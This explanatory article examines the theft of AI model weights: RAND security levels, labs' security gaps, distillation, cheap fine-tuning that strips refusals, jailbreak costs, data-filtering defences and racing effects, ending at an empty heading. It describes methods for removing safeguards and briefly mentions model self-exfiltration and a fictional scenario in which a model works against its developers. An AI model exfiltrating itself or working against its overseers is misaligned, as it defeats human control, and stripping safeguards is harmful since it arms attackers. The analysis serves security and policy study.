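# Why the theft of AI model weights matters for safety: removed safeguards, the spread of dangerous capabilities and faster racing

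## What weight theft is and how well weights are protected

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude, can have hundreds of billions of them or more. Training gradually adjusts these numbers until the model predicts text well and performs the tasks its developer sets. The weights are then stored in files, and anyone with the files, the right software and enough computing hardware can run the model or train it further. Weight theft means copying those files without the developer's permission. The thief may be an outside hacker or an employee.

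Many people who work on AI safety regard such theft as a danger to the public as well as a loss to the company. They argue that a thief can run the model without the restrictions its developer placed around it, which can give dangerous abilities, in hacking or biology for instance, to people the developer would have turned away. They also argue that a rival company or state that gets a leading model for almost nothing can close the gap with its developer, which pushes everyone to move faster and test less. Sceptics reply that theft adds little because capable models are already free to download. Both arguments depend on what a thief gets and how hard it is to get.

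### What a copy is worth

Training a leading model is very expensive. In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train. Storing a copy costs almost nothing by comparison. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Running the model typically takes a server or two of specialised chips, and serving it to millions of people takes a data centre.

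The developer also cannot recall a stolen copy. It can prevent another leak by the same route, but whoever has the files can run them without its servers and copy them again. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report for the US research institute RAND, counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The best-known leak of those years involved LLaMA, which Meta shared with approved researchers in February 2023. About a week later, somebody posted the weights on a public forum. In January 2024, the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a version of an older Mistral model. No one has shown that either leak involved a break-in.

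### What weight theft is not

Most misuse of AI goes through the developer's own service, where the model runs on the developer's machines and customers receive only its answers. Someone who tricks the model into a harmful answer, or logs in with another person's credentials, can use it only for as long as that access lasts. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's summary of the company's own account, describes a case from April 2026. Contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets software send requests to a model. The key gave them access for roughly two weeks to Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had withheld from general release because of its hacking ability. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, and the contractors never accessed the weights. If they had copied the weights,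 Anthropic could not have ended their use of the model by cancelling a key.

Distillation comes closer to theft. A rival sends a model huge numbers of requests, collects the answers and trains its own model on them. The new model picks up some of the original's abilities, but its weights are different. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) accuses seven labs based in China, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Xiaomi and Zhipu, of distillation campaigns since February. Anthropic attributed the largest campaign to operators affiliated with Alibaba. CyberScoop reported that it peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts, or about 850 per account. The figures come only from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the matter, but they give an idea of how much traffic a serious attempt needs and why a developer has some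 chance of noticing it.

A developer can also make the transcripts that a distiller collects less useful for training. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if the attacker gathers roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and training on them brings a real improvement on tests of coding, hacking or biology. To prevent this, Anthropic shows customers a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text, and on one model, Fable 5, a smaller model also paraphrases the remarks that the main model makes between steps of a task. Anthropic tested the defences by training base models on transcripts from its own service. The gain from training fell clearly in coding and hacking, but the results in biology were mixed, and the company calls the defences "not yet highly robust" against a determined attacker. Even so, a distiller has to work through a channel that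 the developer controls, while a thief with the weights can read the model's full reasoning and ask it anything, at any volume, without being monitored.

Thieves also target know-how. In 2023, a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about the company's technology, according to attacksurfaceai's *Closing the AI Security Gap*. Such information can help a rival build its own model, but the rival still has to pay for the training. Stolen weights are already trained, but they go out of date as better models appear, while a good training method may stay useful for several generations of models. A separate RAND report examines the loss of this kind of information.

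Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. An open-weight release is as irreversible as a theft, but the developer chooses it, and can first test the model with publication in mind and hold it back if the results are bad. A developer whose closed model is stolen has usually prepared it on the assumption that filters and account bans would stay in place around it. For example, Anthropic makes Fable 5 generally available and offers Mythos 5 by invitation. According to ai.rud.is, the two have identical weights and differ only in how much the surrounding filters block, so anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would also have Mythos 5.

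A model might in principle also copy its own weights out, which Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) discusses as self-exfiltration.

### RAND's five levels

The usual measure of protection against weight theft is the scale that Nevo and colleagues set out in 2024. They listed about 38 distinct routes, digital and physical, by which someone could get at a model's weights, along with hundreds of real cases in which attackers had used these routes against other targets. In most cases, an organisation open to just one route is open to theft. They then sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation, and estimated which routes each class could use. Each security level on the scale describes a developer that can probably stop attackers of the matching class and every class below it.

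| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Rough upper size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One capable person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups, in routine operations | A hundred specialists, a year, $10 million |
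| SL5 | The most capable states, in top-priority operations | A thousand specialists, several years, $1 billion |

The step from the third level to the fourth is the important one because probably only a state could use about a dozen of the 38 routes. A developer that has blocked every route open to a criminal gang would still have to defend against those. An operation of the fourth class costs up to $10 million, less than a tenth of what Altman said it took to train GPT-4, so a successful theft would be a cheap way for a government to get a leading model.

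The scale is also least certain in its upper half. The experts Nevo and colleagues consulted disagreed widely about what state attackers can do and how to defend against them, and the RAND team offered its levels as benchmarks for planning and warned against using them as a standard. The team said that in 2024 nobody could protect a model that interacts with the internet against the most capable attackers, and that the measures needed might take around five years to develop and install. For the nearer term, it proposed steps such as keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely watched systems, cutting the number of people with access and setting up programmes against insider threats. Most of these steps were feasible within about a year, but the leading companies had not fully carried them out.

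Nevo and colleagues left open which level a given model needs, saying that it depends partly on whether people can already get comparable capabilities elsewhere. Google DeepMind has since used the scale to recommend how well developers should protect models of different abilities.

### Where the companies stand

When the RAND work first appeared, Nevo was worried about future models. Nevo told VentureBeat, in an interview for *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, that it was plausible that "within two years, these models will have significant national security importance." That assessment has held up. On December 2, 2026, the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies pose a significant threat to the encryption that protects banking and government communications.

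Two days later, the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below level 3, which would keep out criminal gangs but not a capable government. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' practices, said they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3."

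Anthropic disputed this, saying RAND had carried out the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. The objection has some force, since a reviewer without access can't see much of what separates one level from the next, such as who can open which files and what the monitoring catches, and could err in either direction. Reuters was unable to confirm the Financial Times story independently. But the dispute is only over whether Anthropic is at level 3 or slightly below it. Nobody in these accounts puts either company at level 4, and attacksurfaceai also places the leading developers at roughly level 3.

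In its August 2026 Risk Report, as summarised by ai.rud.is, Anthropic says that its current protections are aimed at cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. It excludes sophisticated insiders and state attackers who chain together "zero-days", software flaws unknown to the software's makers. Anthropic writes that no frontier developer, itself included, is secure against these two groups. (Anthropic calls its current protections ASL-3, a label from its own safety policy that is unrelated to RAND's SL3.) The exclusion of sophisticated insiders matters to the dispute with the reviewers, because RAND's SL3 covers insiders as well as crime syndicates. How far Anthropic falls short of SL3 therefore depends on who counts as sophisticated. The group could be large if it includes skilled staff at the cloud companies that house the servers.

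The admission does not by itself contradict Anthropic's view that the risks from its models are low. In its February report, the company rated the risk that its models would help someone make known chemical or biological weapons as very low but not negligible, and it listed controls against weight theft among the protections. It was considering individuals and small groups with limited resources, who could hardly carry out a theft that takes a state's capabilities. The reasoning is weaker if a state steals the weights and then loses, sells or publishes them.

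The August report lists ten controls on weights. Two people must approve access, staff need hardware security keys, and cloud system administrators must re-authenticate every hour. Another control limits how fast data can leave the network, which helps protect large models because they take longer to copy. At one megabyte per second, a terabyte takes eleven and a half days to transfer, which leaves time to detect the theft through monitoring. It is hard to judge from outside how well the ten controls work, because Anthropic attached caveats to six of them and redacted the caveats. According to ai.rud.is, the public version does not reveal which six.

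Rosen told the Financial Times that reaching a higher level of security would mean isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control over suppliers and restricting what employees can see. Mehta (2026) adds in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that such measures could slow the development of models. This partly explains why the gap persists, since no company wants to accept a delay that its competitors avoid. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, argues that the government should require the labs to do more.

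CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (September 2026) describes how researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI. The break-in shows that determined people can get inside AI companies, but it does not by itself prove that anyone could have reached the weights, which a company can keep on separate systems.

The Hacktron researchers went public, but an intelligence service that copied a model would keep quiet about it, and the original files would still be in place. The absence of reported thefts by states is therefore fairly weak evidence that no state has managed one.

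Anthropic expects the problem to get harder, and ai.rud.is lists three reasons from the August report. First, the company keeps adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies, which gives attackers more places to try. Second, models are improving faster than defences, and better models attract more capable thieves. Third, stealing the weights becomes more attractive as the alternatives get harder. Someone who wants a leading model without its restrictions can currently open accounts under false names, hide among customers whose data Anthropic does not retain, or distil the model. Stricter identity checks, longer data retention and defences against distillation make these methods harder.

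## Whether safeguards survive theft

A model has two kinds of safeguards. External safeguards run outside the model on the developer's machines and include filters on requests and answers, monitoring, identity checks and account bans. Built-in safeguards are behaviour that the developer has trained into the weights, mainly refusing harmful requests. Someone who steals the weights gets only the built-in safeguards, so the danger of theft depends partly on how easily the thief can remove them.

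### External safeguards

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list what a company can do about abuse while it hosts a model. It can monitor how customers use the model, limit how much they use it, investigate them, cut them off, update its safeguards or withdraw the model. None of these measures work against a thief who runs a copy elsewhere.

A developer could package filters with the weights, as some publishers of open-weight models do, but a thief would have no reason to switch them on. According to *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, a 2025 overview from the UK government's AI Security Institute, users can trivially disable such filters, though they still help against accidents and unskilled misuse.

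Losing external safeguards matters most when a developer relies on them to contain a model's most dangerous abilities, as Anthropic does with Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. Anthropic said that without safeguards, people could misuse the model's abilities in areas like cybersecurity to cause serious damage. It therefore added filters that catch certain requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and distillation and pass them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 doesn't reason well enough to complete these requests. The filters trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions.

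Anthropic gave a small group of cybersecurity defenders and infrastructure providers access to Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5, with the filters lifted in some areas. Nachez, in *Same model, different safeguards*, reports that Anthropic describes the safeguards as a layer of settings that is separate from the weights and that it applies when the model runs. A stolen copy of the weights would therefore be less restricted than the version these partners use, which still has filters in other areas.

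Selling one model as two products saves the cost of training a second model, but it makes the weights harder to guard. Anthropic can vet everyone who uses Mythos 5, but the same weights must also be stored on every server that runs Fable 5 for the general public. The company kept the two-product arrangement for its next version. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Mythos 5.1 was limited to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences.

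### Built-in safeguards

RAND's Sella Nevo doubts that built-in safeguards would slow a thief down. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo said that people can fine-tune the safeguards away, "so those don't really matter."

A stolen model's safeguards can be removed because the model learns them after it has gained its abilities. Those abilities come from pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns to predict enormous quantities of text. The developer then trains it to act as an assistant and to refuse some requests. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, cites the view that this later training often forms a "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath. A model that declines to discuss a toxin still has the facts about it. Fine-tuning on a few examples can reverse the refusals,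 and the examples don't need to teach the model any chemistry.

Researchers showed in 2023 that safety training can be removed cheaply. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) recounts that Qi and colleagues broke the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with about ten examples and less than $0.20. They did the same to Meta's open-weight Llama 2. According to Toh and Jain, Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of the largest Llama 2 chat model, with 70 billion weights, for under $200 of computing.

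Those models are old, but refusals have not become much harder to remove. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute said that someone with a few dozen examples needed only minutes to undo even fine-tuning meant to resist tampering. In May 2026, the Financial Times removed the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without specialist hardware (The Irish Times, *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, 2026). The maker of the software it used said that people had created more than 3,500 altered models with it and downloaded them 13 million times.

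A model that has lost its refusals might also have lost some of its competence, which would make it less useful to a thief. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *TamperBench* by subjecting 21 open-weight models to nine kinds of tampering. They scored each model from 0 to 1 by how fully and convincingly it answered harmful requests, counting only cases in which it lost no more than a tenth of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Under the most effective tampering, every model scored above 0.74, including five versions of a Llama model that other researchers had specially hardened. Without the limit on lost ability, some models scored as very harmful but may have become too incompetent to be of practical help. Tampering can therefore spoil a model, but the results show that a careful attacker can avoid this.

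The 21 models had at most 8 billion weights each, although the team also tested models with 32 and 70 billion. A leading closed model is probably much larger, and changing it would take more hardware. But a thief who can run such a model already has much of what is needed, and the cost would still be tiny compared with that of training. There is also little sign that larger models have stronger refusals. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that safeguards hardly interfered with tests of the hacking skills of two leading Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. This is weaker evidence about models from Anthropic or OpenAI, since those companies may train refusals more thoroughly.

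The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) agrees that attackers can disable safeguards by retraining a model on harmful examples. It adds that reliably testing how well any defence would work in practice remains hard.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

The most promising countermeasure is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights from the start by selecting the training data. The UK AI Security Institute considers this one of the two most important techniques for managing the risks of open-weight models, along with audits that give auditors full access.

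*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the main test. The team trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on a full collection of text and some on a version filtered to remove documents about biology useful for both medicine and weapons. They flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a technical list. The strict filter removed every flagged document, 8 or 9% of the total. In a milder version, a small classifier model checked the flagged documents for the last stage of training and restored those it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

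The team then measured the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Such tests are easy to game, since always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the questions right, so the researchers removed questions that other models could guess from the options alone. In the harder format, where a model judges each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not reduce their general abilities.

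The filtered models also resisted tampering. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on the kind of text removed from their training data for up to 10,000 steps, using about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words), and their scores stayed low. This made them more than ten times as resistant as models with the best defences that developers add after pretraining. One such defence, circuit-breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful subjects. It quickly stopped working even when the team fine-tuned the model on ordinary encyclopaedia articles, but the same fine-tuning did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

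These are good results, but O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 steps is not many. Their attacks took about 17 hours on two chips, and running a few thousand more steps would cost little. They think the main obstacle is finding suitable text. Other researchers spent over $200,000 creating the question set and its accompanying documents, and dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. That could stop a small group, but a state with its own weapons scientists would have less trouble.

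Filtering also does not stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well. Adding circuit-breaking helped, but no defence they tried withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together. O'Brien and colleagues reply that if the information is that easy to find, a person could look it up without a model. This is reasonable for single facts, though a capable model could still help someone combine them. The study does not settle the matter, because its models were too weak to hold a conversation and the team tested them only on multiple-choice questions.

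*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) made filtering more precise by removing individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their models, with up to 1.8 billion weights, were too small to have dangerous abilities to measure. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging because leading models are far larger.

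Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the Financial Times that a model without harmful knowledge might be too naive to notice when someone is using it for harm. Rathi and Radford found the opposite in their setting, where the filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered one did.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with active suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical documents. They then measured how much medical text it took in fine-tuning for each model to match an unfiltered one.

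| Model size (weights) | Filtering alone (tokens) | Filtering and suppression (tokens) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.39 million | 3 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 4 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 14 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 20 |

The ratio rises steeply with size, but the absolute numbers are small. Two million tokens is roughly 1.5 million words, or about a ten-thousandth of the largest model's training text. The numbers are also far below the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, mainly because the two teams used different tests of whether a defence had been broken. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model could answer specialised questions, while Glarou and Jaggi stopped once it predicted medical text as well as a small unfiltered model, which is probably a much easier target.

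Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* why fine-tuning so easily undoes suppression applied after training. In simplified form, they show that one small step of fine-tuning can raise a forbidden ability by at most about η × L × ‖g‖. Here η is the size of the step, L is how strongly the ability responds to changes in the weights, and ‖g‖ is how strongly the new examples push on the weights that matter for that ability. Ordinary suppression lowers the ability but doesn't shrink ‖g‖, so further training can quickly raise it again. In one test, a suppressed model's score for reproducing forbidden facts rose from 0.03 to 0.26 after fine-tuning. Their method shrinks ‖g‖ before release and resisted relearning better than the earlier methods they compared it with.

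But past claims of this kind have not held up well. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that developers often report that such defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers find that the best withstand only several hundred.

### Closed models that sell the knowledge

Filtering suits a developer whose model doesn't need the filtered knowledge, and OpenAI used it for its open-weight models. It is much less attractive to a company that sells advanced biology or hacking skills, because it would remove part of the product. It can also weaken the model in related subjects. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, the error on medical questions rose by 4.09 on their scale. The error on biology questions also rose, by 0.59 compared with 0.16 for general questions, which a customer in the life sciences would probably notice.

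O'Brien and colleagues suggest a way round this for closed models. A company could train the model without the sensitive knowledge, keep that knowledge in a separate database and give the model access to it only when serving trusted customers. Someone who stole the weights would then have to steal the database as well to get that knowledge. This might work for biology, where much of the danger lies in particular facts. It looks less promising for hacking, which depends on general skill in reading and writing code that no developer of a coding model would want to remove.

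A company could also train two models, an unfiltered one for vetted customers and a filtered one for everyone else. It would have to pay for much of the training twice and would still need to protect the unfiltered weights, but it could keep those on fewer machines. Anthropic runs Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the same weights, which suggests it has not found this worthwhile. Stolen closed weights could therefore be worse than published ones. Bengio and colleagues expect the two to pose similar risks, but say the stolen ones would come "potentially without any of the mitigations."

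### Jailbreaks and paid fine-tuning

People can also defeat safeguards without stealing anything, so it is unclear how much a thief gains. One way is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to answer questions it would normally refuse. Another is to pay for fine-tuning, which some developers offer for their closed models. Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to break GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards for under $0.20. Gomes concludes that restricting access to weights does not fix the underlying weakness.

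The cost of finding a jailbreak varies widely between companies' models. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tried 1,500 jailbreaks on each of four leading models in July 2026. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one field, such as chemical weapons or hacking. Finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but they didn't test attacks that adapt to a model's replies, so some may exist.

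A developer can still respond to abuse on its own service. Toh and Jain note that a provider can detect abuse of a fine-tuning service and withdraw access. It can also ban customers who use a jailbreak and change its filters for everyone at once. None of these measures work on a stolen copy. Even on the developer's own service, their success depends on the developer's efforts. Timm and colleagues' experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons in Grok 4.3 and none in its successor, Grok 4.5, but the newer model did no better in the other fields.

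How much theft adds to misuse therefore depends on the model. Stealing Grok 4.5 would give an attacker fairly little beyond what a $58 jailbreak provides, apart from privacy and freedom from bans. Stealing Fable 5 would remove some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. Better external safeguards make misuse through a developer's own services harder, but they also widen the gap between what a customer and a thief can do with a model.

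A stolen copy could also help people attack the service it came from. Bengio and colleagues note that attackers may be able to find flaws in closed models by studying similar open-weight ones, which lets them avoid the monitoring that would normally detect them. With stolen weights, they could practise on the same model the developer is running. They would still have to get past the developer's external filters, which they could not practise on unless they had stolen those too.

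## Who would gain from stolen weights, and whether theft would speed up the race

A thief who removes a model's safeguards can use all of its capabilities, so the danger depends on who the thief is and where the copy goes next. The two main fears are that theft spreads dangerous capabilities and that it speeds up the AI race, and these involve different thieves.

### Who could steal a model and use it

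The argument about dangerous abilities has four premises:

1. A leading model can help people cause serious harm that they could not cause otherwise.
2. The developer's safeguards keep most of that help from them.
3. A stolen copy works without those safeguards.
4. Stolen copies reach people who want to cause the harm and lack only the help.

Fine-tuning removes refusals cheaply, so the weakest premise in the case that theft is dangerous is that copies would reach people who would do harm with them. The table below roughly compares the possible thieves.

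| Actor | Could they steal the weights? | Could they run the model? | What could they newly do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorists and lone attackers | Very unlikely without an insider | Yes, with some technical skill and a rented server | Perhaps make a known biological or chemical weapon |
| Criminal gangs | The best might, from a developer below SL3 | Yes | Hack more and harder targets, sell copies |
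| Rival companies | Perhaps, through an insider or with a state's help | Yes, for many users | Skip training costs, learn methods, build better models |
| States | The most capable probably could | Yes, as far as their chips allow | Hack and do AI research unobserved, perhaps develop new weapons |

The people who would gain most from a model's help with known weapons are unlikely to be able to steal its weights. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry if it meaningfully helps people with only basic training to create known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Such people usually work alone or in small groups, and probably couldn't break into a leading AI company. A state might be able to, but a state with a weapons programme already employs people who know how to make these weapons.

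Anthropic reasoned similarly when it left sophisticated insiders out of its security standard in May 2025. According to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it did so partly because its scenario for known weapons involves large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and it thought a universal jailbreak was more likely to lead to that than theft was. This judgment was reasonable at the time, but it becomes less so as jailbreaks get harder to find.

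The mismatch is much smaller in hacking, because people skilled enough to steal a model can also use it well. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the higher of its two thresholds. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A criminal gang with its own copy could run such attacks continuously, and no provider could ban its accounts.

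Anthropic sets a separate threshold for models that could replace one of the few hundred leading specialists whose expertise is now the main barrier to developing a new weapon on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. It has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from top programmes. A medium-sized state could put together such a team and might also be able to pay for the theft. With new weapons, then, those who would benefit from stolen weights may well be able to steal them.

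### How stolen weights could spread

Even if the thieves are not the people likely to use a model in an attack, the model can pass from one group to the other. A gang could sell copies, an intelligence service could lose one, or a disgruntled employee could post the files online. People who get the model this way do not need the skill to steal it themselves.

After LLaMA leaked in 2023, Meta sent takedown notices, but they did not stop the copying, and within weeks hobbyists were running the smaller versions on laptops. The leak is poor evidence about the damage stolen weights might do, because LLaMA was too weak to be much help with weapons or hacking. The leaker also had no need to keep the weights secret, while a state that stole a leading model would lose much of its advantage by sharing it.

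States do lose secrets, though. In April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools it had obtained from the US National Security Agency (NSA), including one that exploited a flaw in Windows. A month later, somebody used that tool to spread WannaCry, a program that locked more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and forced British hospitals to cancel appointments. The US and British governments blamed North Korea. The tool had thus passed from one of the world's best-resourced intelligence agencies to a much weaker attacker, which used it far more recklessly than the agency would have.

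The comparison with AI models is imperfect because the Windows tool was small and ran on ordinary computers, while a large model needs expensive chips. North Korea is also a state with skilled hackers, so WannaCry does not show that stolen tools reach amateurs. But users can ask a model how to use it, which they could not do with the NSA's tools, so a leaked model might be useful to less skilled people.

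How dangerous a leaked model remains depends on how quickly people can defend against it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which defenders can use AI to find and fix flaws before attackers widely have the same abilities. If a stolen model leaked after that work was done, attackers using it would find fewer flaws. A leak before then could be very damaging, and even afterwards many computers might remain open to attack. Two months before the WannaCry attack, Microsoft had released a fix for the Windows flaw it exploited, but many organisations had not installed it. In biology, a model might stay dangerous for years after better ones had replaced it, because new vaccines and detection systems take a long time to develop and distribute.

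### How theft could speed up the race

The argument that theft would speed up the race concerns thieves who already have money, engineers and chips, which in practice means rival companies and states. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND's follow-up to its report on weights, note that a thief can run a stolen model, fine-tune it and profit from it without doing any further research. The thief saves more than the cost of the final training run, because the finished model also benefits from earlier research and failed experiments. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the last run of its V3 model, but that excluded earlier research and experiments, and analysts put its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

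The thief may also learn some of how the developer built the model. The RAND team uses the term "algorithmic insights" for techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that access to weights can reveal some of them. The files show the model's architecture, for example, but not how the developer chose its training data or which approaches it abandoned. Even this partial knowledge could improve the models the thief trains later.

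A thief can use a stolen model for AI research, including writing code, running experiments and producing training data for a successor. The better the model is at research, the more this matters. A model that could do a whole research team's work would let a rival with enough chips keep improving its AI after the theft.

Theft could also push the company that lost the model to move faster. If its lead has shrunk from a year to a few months, it may shorten its safety tests, release models sooner and postpone research that does not make them more capable. It might do this even if its staff think the tests are important, because they might also think that a less careful rival would otherwise get ahead.

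*AI 2027* is a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, a fictional American company has a model that is good at AI research, and China steals the weights in early 2027. The US government tightens security at the company and authorises cyberattacks on the Chinese project. Later, the company's staff find signs that a newer model is working against them. In one of the two endings, the committee in charge keeps using the newer model anyway, largely because China is only months behind.

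The *AI 2027* scenario illustrates how theft could speed up the race, but it isn't evidence that it would. Even in the story, China has pooled its companies' researchers and chips before the theft, so the theft intensifies a race that has already begun. China also remains behind afterwards because it has fewer chips. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't try to quantify such thefts themselves, but they cite a security forecast written for *AI 2027* as an example of work that tries to.

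### Chips, ageing and the systems around a model

A rival needs far more chips to compete with a developer than to run one copy of its model. This is especially true if it wants thousands of copies to work as researchers, since their experiments would also require chips. A thief with few chips is therefore limited in what it could do. But stolen weights also let a thief skip a training run, which is especially valuable to a country short of chips because it can use them for something else. Restrictions on chip exports thus reduce the value of stolen weights without making them useless.

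Stolen models also become outdated quickly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite estimates that, between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, roughly a threefold gain per year. Developers also increased the computing power used to train leading models about fivefold per year. Together, these gains increased "effective compute", meaning computing power adjusted for better methods, about fifteenfold a year. If that rate held, a leader's newest model would have about four times the effective compute of a stolen one after six months and fifteen times after a year. A thief who could not build on the stolen model would have to steal again to keep up, while one who could, or who had learned something from it about training, would fall behind more slowly.

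A company's lead also depends on its internal data, the software that lets its model use tools, and staff who know how to divide work among many copies of the model. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google expects the speed-up in AI research to come more from whole systems of models and workflows than from a single model. This weakens the argument that theft would speed up the race, though the surrounding software is probably the easiest part to copy. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe techniques like fine-tuning and scaffolding (software that guides a model through long tasks) as relatively cheap and straightforward.

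Rivals can also catch up without stealing the weights. Some of the most valuable insights are short enough to explain in conversation. Participants in RAND's workshop said that even something as important as the transformer, the design behind modern language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. DeepSeek produced models that competed with leading American ones on several tests using about a tenth of the computing power, at least partly through better methods and distillation. Even perfect protection of the weights would therefore preserve only part of a company's lead.

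Brass-Gershovich and colleagues stress that people disagree about whether the spread of general AI abilities is good or bad for society. A rival that catches up might offer cheaper models or weaken a monopoly. The argument that theft is harmful because it speeds up the race also depends on the extra competition making developers less careful.

### Whether a robbed leader would cut corners

Some written evidence suggests that companies' caution depends on their lead over competitors. Anthropic promises that if it builds a model that can automate AI research and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If a capable competitor stole the model, it could end that lead immediately, along with Anthropic's obligation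 to wait.

OpenAI has a clause that could work similarly. If another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change. To avoid "a race to the bottom on safety," it also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. If a thief released a stolen model with its refusals removed, OpenAI could meet that last condition with few safeguards.

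Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that AI developers need to slow down, but he rejects a complete stop partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first." On this view, democratic countries can slow down only as far as their lead over those states allows. If one of those states stole model weights, it would shrink that lead and leave less time for safety work. Amodei also wants to keep the export controls on chips, which protect that lead.

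On the other hand, companies sometimes slow down despite strong competition. According to the Associated Press' *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026), Anthropic is delaying the training of its newest model by at least six weeks to make sure it meets safety standards. That is a short delay, though, and a company whose best model had just been stolen might behave differently.

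The robbed company must also know about the theft before it can react. If a state secretly stole a model and used it for research, others might not notice anything until the state's own models improved, and they might then credit the improvement to its engineers. If the company found out, it might tighten security, which would slow development. So it is fairly plausible that theft would help a well-equipped rival catch up, but much less certain that it would make the leader careless.

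### The companies' reasons for protecting weights

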